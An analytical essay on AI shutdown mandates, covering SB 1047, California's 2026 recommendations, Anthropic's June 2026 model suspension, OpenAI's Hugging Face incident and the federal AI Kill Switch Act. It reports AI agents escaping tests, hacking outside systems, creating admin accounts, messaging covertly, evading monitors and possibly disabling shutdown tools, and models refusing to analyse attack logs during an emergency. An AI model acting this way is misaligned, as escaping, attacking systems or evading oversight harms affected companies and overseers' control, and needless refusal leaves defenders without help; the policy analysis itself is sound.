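### The dispute over the clause in 2024

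Supporters presented the shutdown duty as modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's requirements as "not onerous" and stressed that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control". Its analysis began with a letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems and that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

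The second warning is the better argument for a legal duty. The clause could have required something new even of a developer that hosts its model, because cutting off customers doesn't necessarily stop training runs, internal copies or agents working inside the company's own network. A company might put off building a way to stop all of these, since the work takes time that engineers could spend on the next product and brings the company nothing unless something goes badly wrong.

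Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the whole bill. The best-known objection to the shutdown clause itself concerned open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the "kill switch" would discourage people from building on models they had downloaded, for fear that someone could shut down their work.

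The committee had already rejected this reading in June, when it wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text supports the committee, since full shutdown covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control. A company that released its weights would not have had to build in a way to disable them remotely. Li's concern might still have been partly valid if developers had responded to the bill as a whole by releasing fewer weights, but that is more an objection to the bill's other duties and liabilities than to the shutdown clause.

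The objection is stronger for businesses that use a hosted model. They would have had no say in a full shutdown, and the bill gave them no right to a warning. But they face that risk even without a stop mandate, as Anthropic's customers learned when the company suspended two models in June 2026. A duty to plan for shutdowns might have helped them a little, because a developer that has planned how to stop a model is more likely to have considered who depends on it.

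The clause also drew less opposition in the legislature than one might expect from the public argument. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill, which already included a shutdown duty, by 32 votes to 1.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. He said regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

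His reasons did not include the shutdown clause, but both of his main objections apply to it, one better than the other. A threshold based on computing power and cost has a real weakness. A small model trained to design proteins could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, yet SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability only for the large one.

The objection about high-risk settings is less convincing when applied to a shutdown. A developer can't classify a general-purpose model by its use before training it, because the same model may later write advertisements, buy timber and control pumps. A duty to be able to stop the model is useful because the developer can't foresee all these uses. If the model turned out to do only harmless work, the duty would waste some money, but probably little compared with the more than $100 million the developer had spent on training.

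On the same day, the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to do more to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure. The law provided for the study of possible emergencies, including mass-casualty events, but did not require developers to be able to stop a model that caused one. Two years later, the Office of Emergency Services would advise Newsom on a kill switch.

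### From SB 53 to the 2026 recommendations

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company may choose to include a shutdown in its response. The mid-2025 draft included disclosure of shutdown capacity, but the law's list of what a framework must contain does not.

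SB 53 dropped the cost condition that made SB 1047's coverage depend on the price of chips. It defines a frontier model by computing power alone (more than 10^26 operations) and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California applies the law affects AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so adding a shutdown duty to it could influence other governments.

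The executive order of 18 September 2026 proposed such an addition. In it, Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of a kill switch, which implies that he did not regard the matter as settled, even though his office was already promoting the switch in press releases. Another proposed amendment, on placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, applied only to "large frontier developers". The kill switch proposal had no such limit, so a small company with a sufficiently large model might have to provide one too.

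Kuang called this a "change of tune", but Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had not ruled out the idea. Since the veto, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had also escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

The order referred to agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". A kill switch that can stop every copy of a model in ten seconds is of very little use if the developer learns about an attack months after it began. The order addressed this indirectly by asking the agency to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the switch's usefulness would also depend on how well the developer monitors its own systems.

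Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and legal design at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Goldman counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. Most of the group specialized in policy and governance, and the group was to consult technical researchers on such questions.

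The order referred to a switch, but the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes shutdown protocols, according to the Governor of California. The change could be an improvement if it leads companies to plan the whole process, including who decides and which systems stop first. It would be worse than the original if a company could comply by writing a good plan without having a working way to carry it out. SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring developers to have the ability to shut down their models and to describe in writing when they would use it.

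The recommendations also go beyond shutdown. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This power is relevant to the training part of SB 1047's definition, because a company that uses one model to develop the next may have to stop both.

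No bill has followed yet. Kuang reported in September that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session on AI, but Newsom leaves office in January. Independent checks of a shutdown capability would take longer still, because the executive order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for the organisations that would do the checks.

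## What happens when a hosted model is switched off

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down its model promptly, but it let the developer choose the method. A hosted model should be the easiest kind to stop, since every request passes through servers that the developer runs or rents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in an evening, but OpenAI needed ten days to stop every version of a research model it had never released.

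### The steps of a shutdown

Suppose the model behind the furniture maker's purchasing agent also serves a hospital's transcription service and a bank's help desk. One night, the model starts using a public website to post passwords it comes across in its work.

Before a model is switched off, someone has to notice a problem. The warning will probably come from a monitor that the developer runs, usually a second AI model that checks what the first one is doing. These monitors miss a lot. In a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier models, Anthropic described a test of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

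The engineer on duty at 3 a.m. may have to decide whether to switch off a model because of an alert that may be false. Switching it off would cut off a hospital that uses it, but if the alert is real, waiting would let the model publish more passwords. If only a director may make the decision, the engineer may spend the first half-hour trying to wake the director.

Once they have a decision, engineers stop inference by setting the servers to refuse new requests and either letting the current ones finish or cutting them short. A large service runs copies of the model in several data centres, with software that sends each request to a working copy. Unless the engineers change its settings, this software will treat a deliberate stop as a breakdown and send the traffic to another copy. A-Team Insight, a financial technology trade publication, pointed out that a distributed application may continue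 running elsewhere after one data centre shuts down. To shut the model down fully, the engineers therefore also have to switch off the backup copies and automatic restarts.

They also have to revoke access. Many developers sell their models through cloud companies, which have to close their own routes to the model. The developer's staff may also have internal routes that no customer uses. The developer can cancel the keys that customers' programs use to reach the model, but not the purchasing agent's email password or payment account, which belong to the furniture maker.

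Every service that depended on the model now either switches to a substitute, which is called failover, or stops working. The hospital's transcription service might switch to another company's model within seconds but make more mistakes with drug names. The bank's help desk might show an error message. The furniture maker's purchasing agent might stop, and nobody there may notice for some time because the company keeps three weeks' worth of screws.

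### What a shutdown leaves behind

Switching off a hosted model will leave some tasks half finished. If an AI purchasing agent had ordered timber but not yet recorded the order, the person who takes over may order it again. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this problem by requiring the system to stop in a safe state, but it applies to a single system whose overseer can see what it was doing. A developer that switches off a model used by thousands of businesses cannot see their unfinished work.

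Programs that an agent has already started elsewhere can also keep running. The purchasing agent might have written a program that checks timber prices every hour and buys when they fall below a set level, and started it on a rented server. That program doesn't use the model, so it will keep buying timber after the model has stopped.

The model's earlier outputs remain too. Stopping inference doesn't correct the hospital's transcripts or take down the passwords. If the developer finds that the model has been writing insecure code for a month, its customers have to find and repair that code themselves, perhaps without the tool they would normally use.

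After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to deal with several things the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report, responders shut down six groups of programs that the models had started. They also disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The responders found passwords and keys for Hugging Face's systems in files that the agents had stored with another company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials.

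On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a digital signing key left by the first model's agents and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. Switching off the first model would not have prevented this, because the second model's agents needed only the key.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

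On Thursday evening Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and demanded that both models be taken down within 90 minutes, without giving details of the threat. The law firm HSF Kramer instead attributed the 90-minute deadline to the Commerce Department's formal directive. If the firm is right, Anthropic missed the deadline by a wide margin.

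Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals Anthropic employed. It took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

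IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded that Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore complied within five hours of the letter and nine hours of the telephone call. The technical work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic's leaders were still talking to officials after learning that the order was coming.

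The Next Web (2026) reported that the suspension covered Anthropic's chatbot, its programming and office tools, and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Anthropic also needed Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to cut off access. An AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". AWS did not object, but a shutdown that depends on several companies is not complete until the slowest of them has acted.

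Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. On Friday 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to a limited number of trusted users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This was probably because Anthropic knew who used Mythos 5 and could readmit a list of US organisations one by one. It had no such list for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use.

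The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers it instead. If the classifier had existed on 12 June, Anthropic could have offered to block one kind of request instead of shutting off both models, although the government might not have accepted.

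The two sides never agreed on how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also noted that such controls could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem. Anthropic employs many people from abroad, and a rule based on nationality applies regardless of a person's job.

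### What the suspension cost users

The best-documented complaint came from Legion, a US legal technology company whose software developers work in Canada. In its lawsuit against the Commerce Department, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Business Today, 2026). It said that each day of the suspension disrupted its product and left its engineers idle. Legion was asking a court to overturn the order, so it had an incentive to describe the damage in strong terms. It had also managed without Fable 5 until three days before the order, although a business can rebuild its work around a new model very quickly.

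Anthropic kept all its older models running, including Opus 4.8, so most customers lost their best tool but still had others. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, said in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it had automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. If a run failed, the agent recorded the failure and skipped that cycle while the website stayed up. Cosmic is describing its own product, but the design is sensible for work that can wait, though it would be a poor way to control equipment such as a water pump.

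Other users found that a substitute model can fail without anyone noticing. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, Kondratiuk (2026) described running an important workflow on a backup model the day after the suspension. The instructions needed rewriting, and the backup model's tool calls (the commands a model uses to operate other software) came in a format that didn't match. One reader, Daniel Nwaneri, thought the worst fault was a step that did nothing and raised no error. Somebody usually complains within minutes when a service is down, but a purchasing agent that reports every order as complete while placing none could go unnoticed until supplies run out.

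The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. That is good advice, but following it costs money, because a company has to test its backup regularly and adapt it whenever either model changes. A small firm may reasonably decide that a few days without its agent would be cheaper.

A second American model may not be an adequate backup for governments outside the United States, because it would be subject to the same export laws as the first. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that allies who build their operations on American models are now vulnerable because Washington can cut off their access unilaterally and immediately. One order to one company doesn't establish that the government would deliberately cut off an ally, but allies can't rule it out.

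The episode is good evidence that the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from customers worldwide within hours, even with no stop mandate and little preparation. It is much weaker evidence about an emergency in which the model itself is the problem, because neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 had gone out of control, and customers' agents just stopped getting answers. Researchers have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down in tests, so a developer cannot count on every shutdown going without interference. Closing customers' access also falls short of a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it.

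### Between the warning and the stop

OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 was almost the opposite of Anthropic's. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal research model, so customers lost nothing when OpenAI stopped it. Nobody outside the company had to approve the decision. OpenAI also had warnings weeks before it acted.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity then overloaded an internal software service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its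 cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, 22 days after the on-call staff had decided to let it continue. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the people who could have stopped the test didn't think they needed to. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them a month earlier.

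OpenAI often ran several tests at once, according to four people familiar with its practices cited in a Reuters story carried by CTech. Each test produced so much data, so quickly, that employees struggled to monitor all of them in real time.

Even after OpenAI had decided to act, it took another ten days to stop everything.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active runs of the test |
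| 20 July | Blocked the test from running at all |
| By 23 July | Reported that all work with this family of models had stopped, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the main model, and for its derivatives |
| 29 July | Found one more saved version from the same family, in light use, and shut it down |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone drafting a stop mandate. One version was still running six days after OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family, even though the company controlled the research systems its models ran on and had outside security experts helping with the investigation. A developer that doesn't keep an up-to-date list of every saved version and where it runs will probably overlook one, and it is likely to be one that few people use.

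OpenAI has since changed its rules, mainly to shorten the time before a stop. It extended monitoring in which one AI model reads another's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. This monitoring had not been running on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

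That estimate is encouraging but probably too optimistic. When OpenAI reviewed the old records, it knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve its monitors, but the next incident may look different. Fortune (2026) also noted research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

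An extra day would also have helped only if somebody had used it, as the alert of 27 June shows. The monitoring may therefore matter less than the 30-minute rule, under which responders pause the activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. Under the old practice, the test continued unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

The whole process can take an hour, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and the responders' 30 minutes start after that. On 11 July, agents shared a set of Hugging Face's internal credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting them. A response that took an hour would have been too late to prevent this, but it could have prevented much of what the agents did over the next two days.

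OpenAI therefore wants to take people out of the most urgent decisions. In August it was working on a way to end tests automatically if the responders don't answer, and on tools that would halt every test of a given type across the company. Its eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules on restarting deserve as much attention as those on stopping, since OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July without understanding what had gone wrong.

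Stopping by default is easiest to defend when a stop causes little disruption. Pausing an internal test delays researchers, and even OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the incident didn't interrupt service to any customer. If the company applied the same rule to a model that hospitals use, an unresolved alarm at 3 a.m. would cut off the hospitals half an hour later. A developer might still be right to do that when the danger is great enough, but it would need better monitors and backups before it could do so often.

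### The shutdown mechanism as a target

Attackers could also target a mechanism that can switch off a widely used model. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* made this argument against the House bill. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article argued that a mandatory kill switch would likewise be a deliberate weakness, and that banks, power grids and water systems would be exposed to it as they came to rely on AI agents.

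The article acknowledged that the comparison holds only in part. The Clipper Chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, and nobody can restore that secrecy once a message is stolen. A kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk, which a developer can restore by restarting the model. A water utility that runs its pumps with a hosted model also already depends on somebody else's servers, with or without a mandate.

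A mandate could still make an attack easier, because the features that make a shutdown mechanism useful in an emergency also make it useful to a saboteur. If stopping a model takes dozens of commands in several data centres, sabotage is slow and somebody will probably notice it. Once the developer has built and tested a single command that stops everything within a minute, a hacker or an angry employee needs only that command.

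The attacker might even be the AI system. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster by the day the company began to stop them, and an agent with such access might be able to disable the tools that responders use. An earlier Washington Examiner article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opened with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. The article treated the idea as science fiction, but OpenAI's case makes part of it harder to dismiss. OpenAI's technical report advised other organisations to assume that models may attack the systems that control them.

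If a rule requires a system to stop unless somebody can show that an alarm is false, an attacker could shut it down with a convincing false alarm, without touching the switch. A fully automatic shutdown would also remove the person who might have recognized the alarm as false. A company's report about a competitor can have a similar effect. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) complained that a competitor's private report had set off the June shutdown, with no independent check of its claims. Amazon may well have acted in good faith, since it is also a major investor in Anthropic, but a less scrupulous company could use such a report to get a rival's system shut down.

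A shutdown may also hurt defenders. Security teams use AI to find flaws in their software, repair them and test the repairs, and Rostoum argued that the June order took away a tool for this work without stopping attackers. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. But if Anthropic was right that many weaker models could find the same flaws, defenders could have used those models too, and lost less than the company's supporters claimed.

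Hugging Face's experience is a better example of the dependence, although it didn't involve a shutdown. When the company tried to analyse the logs of the July attack, Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model refused because the logs contained real attack commands. A safeguard had made two hosted models useless to Hugging Face during an emergency, much as a shutdown would have. Tom's Hardware reported that the company turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself.

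Supporters of stop mandates have a partial answer in measures short of a full stop. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the AI Kill Switch Act as requiring the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", where throttling means slowing a system. Rasser proposed a longer ladder:

- For a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer would repair the fault and monitor the model.
- If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would narrow access and keep more detailed logs.
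- For a high-risk ability with weak safeguards, the government would impose temporary restrictions and require repairs.
- Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order.

With such a ladder, if throttling and shutdown used separate credentials, someone who stole only the throttling credentials could do less damage than someone who stole those for shutdown. A security team might also keep its access while the developer cut off everyone else, as Mythos 5's trusted users did for the last few days of June. But the developer has to prepare each step in advance, and Anthropic had not prepared one for a ban based on nationality.

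Backups are the other main answer to the worry about defenders. A hospital that can fail over to another model is much safer from sabotage, false alarms and ordinary power cuts. However, if the purchasing agent that has been ordering too much oak can also fail over, it will carry on ordering. A customer's software therefore needs a way to distinguish a model that the developer has stopped because it is dangerous from one that is down because a server has broken. A short machine-readable notice from the developer would be enough for many uses. The backup for a water supply should probably not be an AI model, since a second model may share the first one's faults.

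The developer can also restrict who may use the control. It could require two people to approve a worldwide shutdown, keep their credentials on a network that its agents can't reach, and record every use. Each of these takes time. If the second person is asleep, a shutdown that the engineers could carry out in one minute may take forty.

Requiring more approvals for larger stops could reduce that drawback. The engineer on duty could pause a single internal test without approval, since a mistake would waste a night's work, but would need a colleague's agreement to withdraw a model from every hospital that uses it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff faced the smaller decision. They could have paused the test, looked into the alert properly and restarted the test the next morning if they had found nothing wrong.

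## A government power to order a shutdown

When OpenAI's on-call staff let a cybersecurity test continue on 27 June 2026, no US official had a power designed to overrule them. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had relied on export law to stop two Anthropic models. Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a power designed for this purpose.

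The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and utilities defend their computer systems. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability, and another 90 to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might have to build the capability before they had official guidance on using it. The Secretary, however, could order an emergency shutdown the day after the bill became law, even if the company had no reliable way to carry it out.

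### Which companies the bill covers

Under the bill Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, and make that technology available to third parties, for example as a hosted model. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

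Under H.R. 9917, a covered technology is an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same figure but counted only the computing power used for training and let the developer estimate the cost. H.R. 9917 uses the word "developed", which could also include failed experiments and producing training data, and it has the Secretary determine the prices.

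The revenue condition is ambiguous, and one reading could exempt every new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from that model in 2025. If "such technology" means one particular model, Anthropic would not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 at any time in 2026, even while people were still discovering what the model could do. If the phrase means all of a company's covered technologies together, the bill would have applied to Fable 5 from its first day, as long as Anthropic's older models had brought in enough money. The second reading is more sensible, and it fits the clause on capabilities, which refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity" and so implies that a company may have several.

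A model that a company uses only internally is harder to cover. Suppose a trading firm spends $300 million developing a model and uses it only to run its own investments. The firm offers nothing to third parties, so it isn't a covered entity, even if the model could break into a stock exchange. A company like OpenAI, which sells some models and keeps others for research, would have to comply for its internal models only if the broader reading of "such technology" applies.

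The definition may also include companies that didn't develop the model. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, so it could be a covered entity if it earns enough from them. Covering Amazon would be useful because Anthropic needed its help to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer.

CyberScoop's opinion article objected that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, and that the bill leaves too much to CISA's discretion. That discretion partly remedies the first problem, because CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account what the technology can do, how companies deploy it and the burden on small businesses. But under the bill, a Secretary who dislikes regulation could still raise the revenue threshold to $50 billion, which would leave very few companies with any duty. Congress could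 prevent this by setting a minimum scope that CISA may extend but not narrow.

### What a covered company would have to be able to do

CISA's rules would require a covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the technology;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The ability to suspend a pattern of use is the most interesting of these because Anthropic lacked that kind of narrow block in June. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the account or pattern, and the grounds include any violation of the law or of the company's own terms of service. That is a low bar for a national security measure, since a person who shared a password with a colleague would meet it. However, the clause requires only that the company be able to suspend access, and the Secretary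 could not compel a suspension without an emergency order.

The bill doesn't define "shut down". The term must mean more than stopping inference and ending access, or Congress would have had no reason to list it separately. SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include training, but H.R. 9917 never mentions training. A company could argue, and a court might accept, that a model still in training has not yet been "developed", so the duty begins only when training ends. That result would be odd, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage before its developer releases it.

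Before writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures that a company could match to a risk's severity and urgency. These include slowing inference, reducing the model's computing power, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Reducing computing power might also apply to a training run. CISA would have to consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

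These graduated measures are optional. Publicity from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, listed throttling among the abilities that developers would need, but it is not one of the four compulsory capabilities. CISA could consider the milder measures, decide that they were too complicated, and require only the blunter ones. A water utility that depends on a hosted model would then be worse off, because it would need to be able to switch to an earlier version.

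### The four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident. The bill lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | What has to happen | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down | An agent disables the command that stops it |
| Serious harm | Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | A faulty controller contaminates a city's water |
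| Concealment | The technology hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes the record of its own purchases |
| Loss of control | The technology pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | An agent obtains its own model's weights without permission |

Only one of these requires harm to have occurred. This makes sense for an emergency law, because an agent that is hiding its actions from a monitor may be about to do something much worse, and an official who had to wait for ten deaths would usually act too late.

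It also makes the definition very wide. The bill does not require any risk, although *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described loss of control as a model carrying out a "risky action" that its developer had not intended. One of the bill's examples is a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation. The furniture maker's purchasing agent would probably qualify if it removed its own $500 spending limit to buy more screws.

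The model's developer would have 15 days after learning of the missing spending limit to report it to the Secretary. Developers whose models run thousands of agents might send CISA many such reports, and its staff would have to find the few that mattered. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary couldn't lawfully shut down a model over an incident this minor. But an official who wanted an excuse to act against a company would seldom wait long for an incident, and the only dispute would then be how far the order could go.

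### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the text may exclude that attack. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI told Roll Call that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". CyberScoop concluded that the bill leaves out the events that prompted it, and Broadband Breakfast pointed to the same problem in November.

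OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were taking a test the whole time. The government's lawyers could reply that actions outside the test environment weren't part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers. On this view, the agents' attempts to escape were part of the test but the attack on another company wasn't. The government probably has the better argument, though it is weakened by the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor confines to a controlled environment.

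Anthropic's incidents would be just as hard to classify under the bill. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an August opinion article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside companies during cybersecurity evaluations. A supplier had given the models internet access they should not have had. The environment was therefore not controlled, so Anthropic could hardly describe the evaluations as red-teaming in the bill's sense, though it could still describe them as structured testing.

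Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke models into dangerous behaviour to learn what they might do, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever it succeeded would run fewer tests. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system affects people or computers outside the test.

Even then, an order might have come too late. OpenAI began to stop the test on 19 July. If it had become aware of the incident that day, its report would have been due on 3 August, five days after it shut down the last known version of the model. Moran has introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act that would require developers to inform the Commerce Department within seven days. That would have moved the deadline to 26 July, but most of the shutdown was over by then. A federal order would be most useful against a company that refused to stop, and OpenAI did not refuse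 once it understood what had happened.

### Dangers that have not yet caused an incident

The sponsors also said that the bill would deal with cases like the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law". This claim is weaker than the one about Hugging Face. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", but in June the government had only a report that people might be able to misuse a model. No one had died, and neither model had escaped or hidden anything. The exclusion for structured testing might also have applied, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model when they found their technique.

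The graduated measures have a different threshold, "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, but the bill doesn't let the Secretary order them on that basis. CISA could require a company to be able to throttle a model that looked dangerous. If the company chose not to throttle it, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident.

Some of the bill's supporters seem to believe that it goes further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The difference may not matter much for a model that resists its operators, since hiding from a monitor is already an incident, but it matters a great deal for a model that obeys users who intend harm. If a model were teaching thousands of users to make a poison, a cautious Secretary might conclude that the government could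 do nothing until ten people had died. A bolder Secretary might call it loss of control, arguing that the model was disobeying its developer in a "high-stakes context".

Congress could close the gap by allowing an order when an incident is imminent. This would help with the poison but also bring back much of what people disliked about June. A company can more easily check whether an incident has happened than whether one is about to happen. If Congress makes this change, it should probably also require better evidence and make the order temporary.

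### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto it. The order could require the company to use any of the four compulsory capabilities, from suspending one account to shutting the model down everywhere. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the data recording what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm it had carried out the order. It would have to do all of this "as soon as practicable".

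Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and lets the company restart it if the order turns out to be a mistake. The notice improves on SB 1047, which gave customers no right to one. It would have to tell each user how the order might affect them, so a hospital could find out whether to expect slower service or none. But the notice comes after the order, perhaps at the same moment as the shutdown, and an operator at a water utility may need more warning.

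The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide. If the Secretary failed to decide, the bill would treat the petition as rejected. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review it.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal is hard to avoid in a real emergency, because otherwise a company could keep a rogue agent running just by filing a petition. The rule on silence is harder to defend, because the company can lose its appeal if the person who issued the order doesn't answer. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require a written explanation to the company.

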